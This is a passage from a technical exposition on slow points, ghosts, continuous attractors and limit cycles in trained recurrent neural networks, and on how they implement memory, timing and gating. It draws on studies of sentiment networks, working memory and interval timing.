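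Running the network cannot fully replace the search, because it misses saddles and cannot rule out a ghost with a very long passage time. Rounding can also create attractors that the equations don't have. In 32-bit arithmetic, a unit with activity 0.7 doesn't change if its update is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With Δt/τ = 0.01, the unit therefore freezes if its velocity is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per time constant. The state should leave a single-unit ghost with that minimum speed and β = 1 after about 1,800 time constants, but in the simulation it would stay there forever. In 64-bit arithmetic, the unit freezes only if its velocity is below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

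The two methods work well in sequence. A short run lets activity along the fast directions decay, so the search starts close to the slow region. In the example with eigenvalues −1 and −0.01, five time constants take the state from (1, 1) to about (0.007, 0.95). An early-stopped search from there returns a point that the network would reach by itself in operation. A descent on q from the unrelaxed state can move across the flow and end at a slow point that no trajectory of the network visits.

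## Slow regions as memory

A network remembers a value by staying close to the state that represents it until the answer is due. A stable fixed point can hold one value this way, and the flip-flop network has eight such points. A single fixed point can't hold a continuous quantity, such as the height of a pulse or a direction, because it would pull the state back to one value and erase any other. To store any value from a range, a network needs a line, ring or sheet of states with no pull along it.

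A single linear unit shows how hard it is to hold a value exactly. If the unit connects to itself with weight w, its activity x follows dx/dt = −(1 − w)x, with time in units of the time constant, and only w = 1 preserves every value. To keep a value within 10 percent for 30 time constants, w has to lie within about 0.003 of 1. Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem. Training doesn't solve it exactly, because no error is left to correct once the drift over a trial is negligible, so the trained network has a line or sheet of slow points.

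### Two numbers on a sheet

The moving-average network of Sussillo and Barak has to remember each of the last two pulses, because their average is not enough to compute the next output. The output should be 0.3 both after pulses of 0.8 and −0.2 and after two pulses of 0.3. If a pulse of 0.4 follows, the output should be 0.1 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. The memory therefore needs two dimensions.

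The network has two inputs. One carries the pulses, which last one second each, and the other signals when a pulse is present, to distinguish a pulse of height zero from no pulse. During training, the target was defined only for a short time before each new pulse. Because the waits between pulses varied randomly from 5 to 30 seconds, the output had to be correct from 5 seconds after a pulse until the next one.

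The state's position on the network's sheet of slow points encodes the values of the latest pulse and the one before it. A new pulse pushes the state off the sheet, and it then settles back onto the sheet at the position that encodes the new pair. Without further pulses, the state would eventually drift enough to lose both values, but it barely moves along the sheet during an ordinary trial.

The chain of linear systems that Sussillo and Barak built from the slow points only partly reproduces this update. In their test, the full network ran for the one second of a random pulse, then the network and the chain each ran for 20 seconds from the same state. The chain's typical error, on a range from −1 to 1, was about 0.08 for the new pulse and 0.27 for the older one.

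They tested weight noise at several levels between 10⁻⁷ and 0.1, using 50 noisy copies of the network per level and 1,000 examples per copy. At a standard deviation of 0.006, the average error was below 0.01, compared with 0.17 for a network that always answered zero. The sheet was still present at this noise level, but one fixed point had detached from it.

### What a disturbance leaves behind

The survival of the sheet is less surprising in light of a theorem that Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, apply to memory networks. Almost any change to the weights destroys a continuous attractor, whether it is a line, a ring or a sheet of fixed points. Their simplest example is a pair of units that inhibit each other:

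dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − w x₂]₊
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − w x₁]₊

The brackets replace negative numbers with zero. When w = 1, every state on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point, with eigenvalues 0 along the segment and −2 across it. The difference D = x₁ − x₂ can therefore stay at any value from −1 to 1.

Changing w to 0.99 makes D decay at a rate of 0.01, and the midpoint becomes the only attractor. With w = 1.01, D grows at the same rate, so the two ends attract and the midpoint is a saddle. If w stays at 1 but one unit's bias goes from 1 to 1.01, D rises steadily by 0.01 per time constant until it reaches one end. For a stored value of D = 0.5, the results are:

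| Change | Where the state can rest | D after 10 time constants | D after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | anywhere on the line | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| w = 0.99 | midpoint | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| w = 1.01 | either end, or exactly at the saddle | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| bias of x₁ = 1.01 | one end | 0.60 | 1.01 |

All three damaged systems are usable as memories for the first few time constants, though they behave quite differently in the long run.

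Fenichel's theorem generalizes this. It requires a bounded, connected continuous attractor, smooth equations, and attraction toward the attractor that is clearly faster than motion along it. If the disturbance is small enough, a slightly deformed copy of the attractor remains nearby. States still fall onto this copy and move along it at a speed proportional to the disturbance, though they may leave over an edge. The corner in the brackets violates the smoothness condition, but the result still holds for piecewise linear systems like this pair if the line attracts from everywhere, as it does here.

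Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If the fastest motion on a slow manifold has speed η, then some change to the equations of motion, nowhere larger than η, turns the manifold back into a continuous attractor. The top speed therefore measures how far a network is from a perfect memory. This distance allows any change to the equations, though, and there may be no choice of weights that produces exactly the required one.

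The top speed η also limits the error. Averaged over all starting points on the manifold, the state moves at most ηt by time t. This is the drift formula T√(2q) with the largest q on the manifold. For the pair of units with w = 0.99, the top speed is 0.007, so the bound after 10 time constants is 0.07, and the actual average is 0.034. After 200 time constants the bound equals the length of the whole line, so it no longer limits the error.

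What happens next depends on where the fixed points are. Ságodi and colleagues note that after a disturbance, a ring either has alternating attractors and saddles or has no fixed points, in which case the state travels around it. When they changed the weights of a six-neuron model of how a fly tracks its heading, the ring of fixed points broke up into 2 to 12 isolated ones. The number depended on the direction of the weight change and stayed the same over a range of change sizes.

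### Rings in trained networks

The theorem describes the neighborhood of a continuous attractor, but trained networks could in principle lie outside it. Ságodi and colleagues therefore trained networks on two tasks with a circular variable. In one, the network had to add up turning speeds to track a heading. In the other, the memory-guided saccade task, it had to remember a target's direction and report it later. They used plain networks with one of three activation functions, LSTMs, and networks of gated recurrent units (GRUs), each with 64, 128 or 256 units. They trained ten networks of each kind and size, with noise in the state.

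All the analyzed solutions contained a slow ring. Usually the ring contained alternating attractors and saddles, but less often the state moved along slow cycles. In the two networks with plotted eigenvalues, the largest eigenvalue stayed near zero along the ring and was well separated from the next, as the theorem requires.

Within the trained duration of 256 steps, the memory error stayed below the bound set by the top speed on the ring. At much longer delays, it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, as expected if the state drifts to the attractor on its side of the nearest saddle. With k evenly spaced attractors, the average final error is 90/k degrees, which is 22.5 degrees for four attractors and 7.5 for twelve. Two networks can perform equally well for 256 steps and differ by this much afterward, so tests at the trained duration would not reveal the difference.

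Parts of the method favored this outcome. The team found the rings by running each network without input and keeping the stretches where activity moved slower than a threshold, so the cutoff matters here as well. Noise during training favors states that attract nearby states. For the analysis of long delays, the team kept only networks with a normalized error below one percent. They also point out that the theory doesn't exclude good solutions far from any continuous attractor, such as networks that pass activity along a chain of units.

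*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) describes networks that seem to come closer to a perfect ring. They use divisive normalization, in which each unit's activity is divided by the pooled activity of others, as in some models of the cortex. On the saccade task, nearly all their fixed points were marginal, neither attracting nor repelling along the manifold, and this held across random seeds and network sizes. The top speed was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. If that is the movement per step, the average drift over 100 steps is at most 0.1 for a top speed of 10⁻³ and 0.01 for 10⁻⁴. The speed is more informative than the classification, because a point counts as marginal when its eigenvalue is within a chosen tolerance of neutral, so the points on a very slow ring could be classified the same way as those on a perfect one.

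### What the network has to remember

The shape of the slow region depends on what information the training demands. Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, showed this with networks of 512 units trained to steer an agent through a square arena. The agent could see only the eight cells around it and had to find a reward in one of two places. They first trained some networks on random walks to report mainly the agent's position, and others to report mainly which wall it had touched last. They then froze the recurrent weights and used reinforcement learning to adjust only the output.

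They then let recorded states relax in one typical network of each type. The position network had slow points that mapped out the arena in four smooth, roughly flat sheets, one for each wall the agent could have touched last. The wall network had four separate slow points, which were slower than the position network's. A network without the preliminary training had no clear slow points and relied on a brief transient memory.

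Position networks did better than wall networks when Xu and Barak placed obstacles in the arena, but worse when they stretched it. An agent that has stored the last wall can repeat the same sequence of moves in an arena of any size, while one that has stored its position can more easily find a way around a new obstacle.

### Leaky lines in sentiment networks

Some years before the theory of Ságodi and colleagues, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* reported line attractors in networks trained to read real reviews word by word and classify them as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the search found about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸ along a curve. Positive words moved the state toward one end of the curve and negative words toward the other, so its position kept a running total. The result held across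 four architectures and three sets of reviews, except in at least one plain network, which had an unstable oscillation.

The line is a leaky counter that is adequate for reviews but would be poor for a text as long as a novel. With q averaged over units, the cutoff means that a typical unit changes by at most 0.0001 per word. At constant speed, this adds up to less than 0.02 over an average review of 175 words, which is very little for a unit that ranges from −1 to 1. The eigenvalues indicate a less exact line. The slowest mode decayed with a time constant of about 1,000 words, so by the end of an average review it keeps 84 percent of what the first word contributed. The next two modes, with time constants of about 100 words, keep 17 percent.

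The linear description was even less accurate. Its prediction of the next state was off by around 10 percent at each step, and these errors accumulated until the trajectories diverged. The linearized network classified reviews much worse than the original LSTM, but a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 percent worse. The evidence is therefore stronger for the idea that the network adds up word values than for the particular linear equations derived from its slow points.

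Adding up words also ignores their order, which the better networks use. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words of Yelp reviews lowered a GRU network's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, close to that of a model that only counts words. They traced the difference to words like "not" and "extremely". Such a word pushes the state off the line, and the network responds differently to the words that follow until the state returns, within about 5 to 10 words. Two directions accounted for 96 percent of the variance in these displacements, with average decay times of 2.6 and 4.3 words. When they removed the state's component in these directions at every step, the effect of context disappeared, but the network still added up words.

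So the network has a second, short memory that consists of ordinary decaying activity, which a search for small q would miss because no slow point is involved. Adding these effects to a plain word count raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.6 to 95.6 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for the GRU network. Each word's effect on the output also starts out large and falls to its lasting value over about 50 words, which gives the end of a review extra weight.

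### One slow point per class

A category is easier to remember than a continuous value, because the state may drift as long as it stays on the right side of a boundary. Haviv, Rivkind and Barak (2019), in *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how long such a memory lasts. Their networks received a sequence of 20 noise images with one real picture among them, either a handwritten digit from MNIST or a small photograph from CIFAR-10. When a trigger arrived at a later step, the network had to output the picture's class, one of ten. At all other steps it had to output "null". The recurrent layer had 200 GRU or LSTM units for the digits and 400 for the photographs, which first passed through a convolutional network.

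Training on the full task failed because the networks learned to answer "null" every time. Haviv and colleagues therefore used two curricula, which are training schedules that begin with an easier version of the task. The vocabulary curriculum started with two classes and added the others one by one. The delay curriculum used all ten classes from the start but lengthened the sequences from 6 steps to 20.

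At the trained delays, the two curricula gave similar accuracy. On unseen photographs, the GRU networks reached 72.0 percent with the delay curriculum and 69.8 percent with the vocabulary curriculum. As the delay grew beyond the trained range, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and the delay curriculum did clearly better for both unit types and both kinds of picture. In a GRU network trained on digits, the states formed ten separate clouds after 20 steps. After 1,000 steps, some clouds had shrunk to a point and others had vanished, so the network had attractors for some digits and only temporary memories for the rest.

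Haviv and colleagues then searched for a slow point for each class. They started from the class's average state after a delay of 15 steps, fixed the input to the average noise image, and adjusted the state to reduce its speed, the distance it travels in one step. For every class, the search reached a minimum of speed where the network's output was still that class. They compared the speed at this minimum with the class's accuracy after a long delay, 1,000 steps for digits and 500 for photographs, using ten networks per setting for digits and five for photographs. Classes with slower points had higher accuracy in every combination of image type, unit type and curriculum. The delay curriculum also produced slower points on average. The relation between speed and accuracy also held in a matching task that the networks learned without a curriculum.

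Haviv and colleagues' speed measure treats fixed points and ghosts alike, but the ghost formula suggests why a memory fault could stay hidden during training. With β = 1, a ghost holds the state for 20 steps if its speed is about 0.025, but for 1,000 steps only if its speed is about 0.00001. A network could therefore remember a class perfectly at the trained delay of 20 steps even if the class's slow point is 2,500 times too fast for a delay of 1,000. For LSTMs, they computed the speed from the hidden state and the tanh of the cell state, so drift in a saturated cell adds little to the measured speed.

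### Where the slow points came from

Haviv and colleagues traced the slow points backward through training to see how they had formed. They took a slow point from the finished network, used it as the starting state for a search in the network one training step earlier, and repeated this for each earlier step. Under the delay curriculum, the points slowed down gradually. Under the vocabulary curriculum, the speed of every point jumped each time a new class was added. The oldest classes did not end up with the slowest points, although their points had the most time to settle.

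New classes took over existing slow points. In one network, the slow point for the digit 8 had represented the digit 5 before 8 was introduced. When 8 was added, accuracy fell for all the old digits, and most for 5. Over all class introductions in three training runs, the class whose slow point was taken over lost significantly more accuracy than the others. Haviv and colleagues tested with stronger noise than in training to make this effect easier to see.

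After a sudden jump, the search for a point might land on a different one. However, each point moved less across a jump than its distance from the other points, which supports treating it as the same point before and after.

### Slowing the memory down

Speed and accuracy could be correlated without speed being the cause. A class that the network separates well may have both a slower point and a wider basin, and the wider basin may be what protects the memory. Consistent with this, the clouds of states were more spread out under the vocabulary curriculum, where accuracy was lower. The correlation is still useful because an analyst can measure the speed of a class's point to predict whether the network will remember that class through a long delay, without having to run the delay.

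Haviv and colleagues went further and changed the speed. After 140,000 training steps they trained for another 5,000 with a new loss:

L′ = L + λ Σ S(ξᵢ)

Here L is the ordinary loss, S(ξᵢ) is the speed at a point ξᵢ that represents class i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The point ξᵢ was either the slow point of the class or the average of its states, which takes less computation. Both versions greatly improved accuracy at long delays and left it practically unchanged at the delays used in training. They also made the slow points slower. Control networks that trained for the same 5,000 steps without the penalty improved far less, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

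This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, because the experimenters controlled the penalty. It shows that penalizing speed at one point per class is enough to lengthen the memory. But gradient descent adjusted all the weights, so the longer memory could also come from wider basins or stronger attraction toward them. A narrower test would keep the weights fixed, add a small constant input that speeds up or slows down one class's point, and check whether the memory of that class alone fades sooner or later.

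The penalty also requires the designer to know in advance what the network must remember, and roughly which states represent it. Here that was easy, since the task has ten classes and the average state of each class is a good guess for the state that represents it. For the moving-average network, a designer would have to apply the penalty over a sheet of states. Haviv and colleagues name language as an open problem, because a text has no predefined set of things to remember.

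### Slowness and connectivity

Abulikemu and colleagues studied the same question through network structure, training five networks for each of 45 healthy people and 47 people with schizophrenia. They imposed a connectivity pattern based on each person's scan. The pattern follows a gradient from sensory to association areas, which was narrower on average in the patients. Broader gradients went with slower points, whether the team measured the gradient in the scans or in the trained weights. For the trained weights, the rank correlations between the gradient and energy were −0.50 and −0.45, so the gradient accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in rank.

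They concluded that these networks were also more stable, based on a smaller largest eigenvalue at the slow points (correlations of −0.42 and −0.38). In a discrete-time network, a continuous memory is best when this eigenvalue is exactly 1, since a larger one makes errors grow and a smaller one makes the stored value fade. Lowering the eigenvalue is therefore an improvement only until it reaches 1.

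Because the team imposed the gradients, the differences between networks come from the imposed patterns and not from chance in training. But networks with a broader gradient also tended to have lower task loss (a correlation of −0.61), so slow points may simply be a mark of a well-trained network. The reported results include no delays longer than those in training and no attempt to change the speed directly. They link connectivity to slowness, but the evidence that slowness lengthens memory still comes from experiments like that of Haviv and colleagues.

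## Slow regions as timers

Unlike a memory state, which should last until the answer is due, a timer state has to end at the right moment. A ghost can work as a timer because the time it takes to pass through it depends on r, which training can adjust. Trained networks also solve timing tasks with limit cycles. Recordings from monkeys suggest another method, in which a steady input sets how fast the activity moves along a path of fixed shape.

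### A delayed switch

Suppose the state starts at the ghost, and the readout gives 0 while x is small and 1 once x is large. The state escapes after a time π/(2√r), so a wait of T requires

r = π²/(4T²)

For T = 100 this gives r ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Almost all of the movement comes at the end: x is only 0.016 after 50 time units, 0.1 after 90, and 1 after 99. The readout threshold therefore has little effect on when the response occurs. A threshold of 1 triggers it one time unit before the escape, and a threshold of 10 triggers it 0.1 time units before.

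The wait is much more sensitive to r. Differentiating the formula shows that an error of one time unit corresponds to a change in r of π²/(2T³), which is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for T = 100. The tolerance shrinks with the cube of the wait:

| Wait T | r for a start at the ghost | Change in r that shifts the wait by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| 40 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
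| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

In relative terms the requirement is the same for every wait, since a 2 percent error in r always shifts the wait by 1 percent. Long waits are still harder to set because r is a small difference between much larger quantities. The rank-one networks of Dinc and colleagues show this. Their weight matrix is the product of two vectors, m and n, so one variable, κ = Σ nᵢxᵢ, describes the recurrent dynamics. At a ghost κ* its speed is

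γ = −κ* + Σ nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ* + bᵢ)

A long wait requires the sum to cancel κ* almost exactly, and an error in any weight or bias adds to γ at its full size. At T = 1,000, even 32-bit precision becomes a limit. Numbers between 0.5 and 1 are spaced 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a bias in that range that adds directly to the velocity can change the wait only in steps of about 12 time units (with β = 1). A network can make finer adjustments by combining small changes to many weights.

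Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-one network of 100 units to wait 100 milliseconds, or ten time constants, and it learned a speed minimum just above zero. If its state started at the ghost, r would be about 0.025, and if the state had to cross the whole bottleneck, r would be about four times as large.

A timer is more reliable if the state crosses the whole bottleneck than if it starts at the ghost. For a state that starts at the ghost, a shift of δ in the starting position changes the wait by about δ/r. At T = 100, a shift of 0.001 changes the wait by four time units, compared with only 0.001 for a state that starts at x = −1. Crossing the whole bottleneck also makes the tolerance for errors in r four times wider.

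A ghost is better at signaling the end of a wait than at tracking the time elapsed during it. Halfway through a wait of 100 units, the state has moved 0.016, and a little noise would hide how much time has passed. Stine and Jazayeri (2025), in *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing*, note that a neural population can represent elapsed time only if it is never in the same state at two different times. A state passing through a ghost meets this condition in principle, but the states in the middle of the wait are so close together that a readout could hardly separate them.

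### Timing with a cycle

A limit cycle can produce the same delay without any slow region. Kurtkaya and colleagues use a toy model in which the state circles at constant speed and is drawn back to the circle if something pushes it off. One coordinate follows

x(t) = sin(2πft)

where f is the frequency, and the output is 1 whenever x is negative. The output therefore stays at 0 for half a period and then switches to 1. A wait of T requires f = 1/(2T).

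At T = 100 the cycle's frequency is 0.005, and a change of 5 × 10⁻⁵ shifts the switch by one time unit. That tolerance is ten times the ghost's. The cycle's tolerance shrinks with the square of T and the ghost's with the cube, so at T = 1,000 the cycle's tolerance is a hundred times the ghost's.

The cycle's disadvantage is that the state keeps going around after the response, so the output returns to 0 and later to 1 again. This doesn't matter if the task ends with the response. If the output has to return to 0 after the response, the cycle even has an advantage, because its output does so anyway. Moving the threshold shortens the response to the required length.

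A single ghost in one dimension can't solve that version of the task, because the state moves in only one direction and never comes back once it crosses the threshold. In a network with more dimensions, the path after the ghost could bend back across the threshold and end at a fixed point, but the network would have to learn this extra structure.

### Which timer training finds

Kurtkaya and colleagues studied whether networks learn to keep time with slow points or limit cycles. They first trained 100-unit networks of rank two, whose dynamics they could draw in a plane, on delayed activation with a delay of 75 milliseconds and a response of 10 milliseconds. The outcome depended on the learning rate, the size of each training step. At a rate of 1, the network failed and its gradient dropped to nearly zero. At 0.01 it learned a limit cycle, and at 0.0001 it learned a slow-point solution. In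 both successful networks, units became active one after another during the trial, but only the limit-cycle network repeated the sequence afterwards.

A network can also switch from one mechanism to the other during training, so the mechanism an analyst finds can depend on when training stops. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, a response of 50 and a learning rate of 0.01, the network had formed a line of slow points by training step 40,000. By step 67,000 the line had bent, and by step 130,000 the network ran on a limit cycle. Kurtkaya and colleagues chose a learning rate close to the border between the two mechanisms, which may be why the line of slow points didn't last.

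Adding a post-reaction period of 30 milliseconds hardly changed how well the networks performed, but most of them now learned limit cycles. In a larger set of 1,600 rank-two networks, 100 for each condition, limit cycles also became more common as the delay grew, and the post-reaction period raised their share much further.

The largest experiments trained 100-unit networks, with no restriction on rank, on delayed cue discrimination. The cue lasted 30 milliseconds and the response 50, and the delay ranged from 0 to 400 milliseconds in steps of 20. Kurtkaya and colleagues trained 63,000 networks without a post-reaction period, using learning rates from 0.001 to about 0.3 and 100 random starts for each combination of delay and learning rate. They trained another 6,300 with a post-reaction period of 50 milliseconds. Including the control experiments, they trained about 80,000 networks.

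Limit cycles became dominant as the delay grew, and slow-point solutions became more common as the learning rate fell. Training failed above a certain learning rate, which was lower for longer delays. No slow-point solutions appeared when the task included the post-reaction period.

### How the learning rate depends on the delay

In the toy models, training fails when one step overshoots so far that the output never switches on during the trial. The loss is then flat, so the gradient is zero and training cannot recover. For the cycle, this happens when f falls below 1/(2(T + R)), where R is the length of the response. The critical learning rate, above which training fails, falls as 1/T² if R equals T and as 1/T³ if T is much longer than R. For a ghost, the same reasoning gives an exponent between 4 and 5.

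To compare the networks with these predictions, Kurtkaya and colleagues estimated the longest delay that networks could learn at each learning rate by fitting a saturating curve to the results over all delays. They then fitted a power law to the pairs of learning rate and longest delay. They used the same procedure for the longest delay at which slow-point solutions still appeared.

| Task and boundary | Fitted exponent | R² | Predicted range | Cut in learning rate for twice the duration |
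|---|---|---|---|---|
| no post-reaction period, limit of learning | 2.72 ± 0.07 | 0.98 | 2 to 3 | 6.6 times |
| no post-reaction period, limit of slow-point solutions | 4.05 ± 0.10 | 0.99 | 4 to 5 | 16.6 times |
| post-reaction period, limit of learning | 2.65 ± 0.23 | 0.93 | 2 to 3 | 6.3 times |
| no delay, response of varying length | 0.38 ± 0.02 | 0.97 | none | 1.3 times |

The control in the last row shows that the steep dependence comes from the delay. The networks in that row had to respond immediately and keep responding for up to 400 milliseconds, and the length of the trial hardly mattered. In another control, units with a time constant of 20 milliseconds showed a similar pattern.

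The predicted ranges are wide, but the toy models allow a closer comparison. For a response of 50 milliseconds, the cycle's formula gives an exponent of 2.5 at a delay of 60 milliseconds and 2.9 at 300, and the measured 2.72 falls between them. The ghost's predicted exponent rises from 4.2 at 30 milliseconds to 4.5 at 100. The measured 4.05 is slightly below this range but far above the cycle's exponent.

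This gap is the best evidence in the study that the slow-point solutions resemble ghosts. Repeating the toy calculation for even drift along a slow manifold, with drift speed as the trained parameter, gives an exponent between 2 and 3, the same as for the cycle. An exponent near 4 fits a bottleneck much better. However, slow-point solutions became rare at delays above 100 milliseconds, so the fit depends on a narrow range.

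The classification is a weaker point. Kurtkaya and colleagues let each network run on after the trial, extracted the two main directions of its activity and measured how much of the variation in the resulting correlations was slow. They labeled the network a slow-point solution if at least half was slow, and a limit cycle otherwise. They did not search the 80,000 networks for speed minima, so a network that takes a curved detour and then rests at a fixed point could get the slow-point label without having a ghost, and a limit cycle that pauses at a ghost on every cycle could be labeled a plain limit cycle.

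The success criterion has a similar gap. A network passed if its accuracy and the relative strength of the correct output both averaged at least 0.8 over the last tenth of training. Both measures cover only the response window, so a network that answered too early could pass. The loss function discourages this, however, because it gives the 50 milliseconds of the response the same total weight as the rest of the trial.

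The exponents have also changed between versions of the paper. In February 2025, Kurtkaya and colleagues reported 2.40 without a post-reaction period and 1.57 with one, based on about 35,000 networks. The second value was outside the predicted range. The June 2025 version, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, has the values in the table. The shift from 1.57 to 2.65 is several times the stated error of 0.23, so that error probably leaves out much of the uncertainty, such as that from the choice of curve for finding the longest learnable delay.

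### An input that sets the speed

A ghost timer in a fixed network produces one waiting time, but an animal often has to choose between several. Stine and Jazayeri describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which monkeys had to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds after a signal before responding. The color of a cue indicated which interval applied, and the intervals switched unpredictably, so the monkeys couldn't relearn the timing between trials.

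Neurons in the dorsal medial frontal cortex had complicated activity profiles that rose and fell during the wait. On long trials, the profiles had the same shape but were stretched in time. The population therefore passed through much the same sequence of states on both kinds of trial, but more slowly on the long ones. In contrast, neurons in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain that sends signals to this area, stayed at a roughly constant level of activity during the wait, and that level depended on the cue.

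A steady input can't change the speed of a linear network's dynamics. If the network starts at rest and the input doubles, the activity doubles at every moment, so the state follows a larger path with the same timing. The time constants depend on the connections, which the input doesn't change. Neuromodulators could change the speed by altering connection strengths, but the projections from the thalamus to the cortex are not directly part of the brain's neuromodulatory systems.

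Input can change the speed of a nonlinear unit by moving it to a flatter part of its response curve. For one tanh unit with a weight of 1 to itself, a small displacement decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − s), where s is the slope of the tanh at the unit's current total input. At a total input of 0.33, the slope is 0.9 and the time constant is 10τ. At 0.46, the slope is about 0.81 and the time constant is 5.3τ. This increase of 0.13 in total input speeds up the unit by a factor of 1.875, the ratio of the monkeys' two intervals.

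In a network, this change in slope affects some directions more than others. A direction with an effective weight of 0.9 instead of 1 would speed up by a factor of only 1.4. The path would then bend because some components would change faster than others. Preserving its shape requires connections that speed up all the relevant components together. Stine and Jazayeri argue that low-rank networks suit this purpose because they involve few patterns of activity, which a steady input can control.

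Wang and colleagues also trained recurrent networks with this arrangement. According to *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits*, a brief cue pulse starts the activity, a steady input sets its speed, and the response comes when a particular pattern appears across the units. Hardy, Goudar and colleagues (2018), in *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves*, found that suitably trained networks can stretch and compress a pattern over a range similar to humans'. Timing in the networks was also more precise at faster speeds, a prediction that experiments with people confirmed.

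Changing the time constant of the whole network is a more direct way to control speed. The model in *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently* does this to move faster or slower along a path, and rotates the input to choose a different path. The study suggests that steady inputs could approximate a change of time constant by pushing neurons toward saturation.

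### The wait and the exit

A ghost and a path with adjustable speed can produce the same two intervals, but they differ in which part of the interval becomes longer. With s for the time left before the escape, the solution for the ghost is

x = √r cot(√r s)

When s is much shorter than the whole wait, this is very nearly x = 1/s, which does not depend on r. The exit therefore takes the same time however long the wait was. By contrast, when the speed along a path is adjustable, the duration of every part stretches by the same factor.

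The table compares the two for waits of 100 and 200 units. The scaled path in the last column passes through the same states as the ghost timer with T = 100, but at half the speed.

| Part of the interval | Ghost, T = 100 | Ghost, T = 200 | Scaled path, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from x = 0 to 0.1 | 90.1 | 190.0 | 180.2 |
| from x = 0.1 to 1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 17.8 |

The difference would be large enough to measure in the monkeys' task. If the last part of the path took 100 milliseconds on short trials, then on long trials it would take about 100 milliseconds with a ghost and 188 with a scaled path.

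To test more than the last part, an analyst could match each state on the short trajectory to the closest state on the long one and plot the time on long trials against the time on short trials. A scaled path gives a straight line with a slope of 1.875. A ghost gives a curve that is steepest in the bottleneck, where the speed is proportional to r. Since r is proportional to 1/T², the slope there is 1.875², or about 3.5, and it falls to 1 during the exit. If the state enters from outside the bottleneck, the slope is also 1 at the beginning.

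The prediction assumes that the input changes the speed at the ghost and leaves β unchanged. This is reasonable for long waits, because γ is then so small that a tiny change in input alters the wait while barely changing β. A change in the time constant of all units would also stretch a ghost timer's exit, making it indistinguishable from a scaled path in this test. A constant-speed limit cycle would also count as a scaled path, because it stretches evenly when its frequency changes.

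In recordings, response times vary more on long trials, so averaging activity aligned to the start signal blurs the exit and makes it look stretched even if it isn't. Aligning each trial to the response avoids this. Activity linked to the movement may last equally long on all trials and look like the fixed-duration exit from a ghost, so the comparison should stop before the movement begins.

The spread of response times gives a further test. When weak, independent noise acts along the slow direction and the state crosses the whole bottleneck, the standard deviation of the passage time is

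SD = √(3πD/4) (T/π)^(5/2)

At D = 10⁻⁷, the standard deviation of the wait at a ghost is about 0.5 for a wait of 50, 2.8 for 100 and 16 for 200. The same kind of noise on a scaled path gives a standard deviation proportional to T^(3/2). Human timing roughly follows Weber's law, in which the spread is proportional to the interval, and the networks of Hardy and colleagues reproduce this. This noise alone does not produce Weber's law in either a ghost or a scaled path. A scaled path follows the law if its speed varies from trial to trial by a fixed percentage. A ghost would follow it if r varied by a fixed percentage, but this is less likely because r is a small difference between large terms. Errors of fixed size in r would make the spread grow as T³.

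Weber's law and the stretched profiles in the monkeys' cortex both favor a scaled path over a single ghost in that task. The profiles don't settle the matter, because their overall shape doesn't show how long the exit takes. It is unclear whether anyone has measured the exit separately, in recordings or in trained networks. Kurtkaya and colleagues trained each network on one delay, so their study doesn't compare exit times across delays. But they have published the networks, and an analyst could take one with a slow-point solution, shift its biases to lengthen the wait, and time the exit before and after.

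## Slow regions in gating and decisions

A timer's weights fix the moment of its response in advance, but many tasks require a network to wait for a signal before responding, or to choose between two responses based on a stream of evidence. Slow regions can serve both purposes. In a gate, the signal can change r so that a resting state becomes a ghost while the signal lasts.

### An input that moves r through zero

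Add an input I to the normal form and set the resting value of r to −0.01:

dx/dt = −0.01 + I + x²

Without input, the system has an attractor at −0.1 and an unstable point at +0.1. The state rests at the attractor, and the gate is closed. Raising the input I to 0.01 makes the two points merge at zero. Any stronger input removes both and leaves a ghost at x = 0, so the state begins to move right. When the input ends, the fixed points reappear. If the state has not yet passed +0.1, it slides back to −0.1. If it has, it keeps moving right and the gate opens.

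With r = I − 0.01, the shortest input that opens the gate lasts

T = (2/√r) arctan(0.1/√r)

| Input I | r during the input | Shortest duration that opens the gate | Input times duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | never opens | none |
| 0.011 | 0.001 | 80 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 15.7 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 4.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A strong input pushes the state across the gap of 0.2 before the flow has any effect, so whether the gate switches depends only on the product of the input's strength and duration. When the input is near the threshold, the state moves slowly past the ghost, and the gate needs more than four times as much total input to switch. The ghost therefore prevents weak signals from switching the gate unless they persist.

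The state moves slowly, but a small difference in input duration decides whether it escapes. An input of 0.02 that lasts 15 time units brings the state to 0.087, and it then returns to rest. After 16 units the state is at 0.106 and escapes, but it needs another 17 units to reach 1 because it has only just passed the unstable point. When the input is barely sufficient, the state passes through two slow regions, the ghost while the input is on and the neighborhood of the unstable point after it ends.

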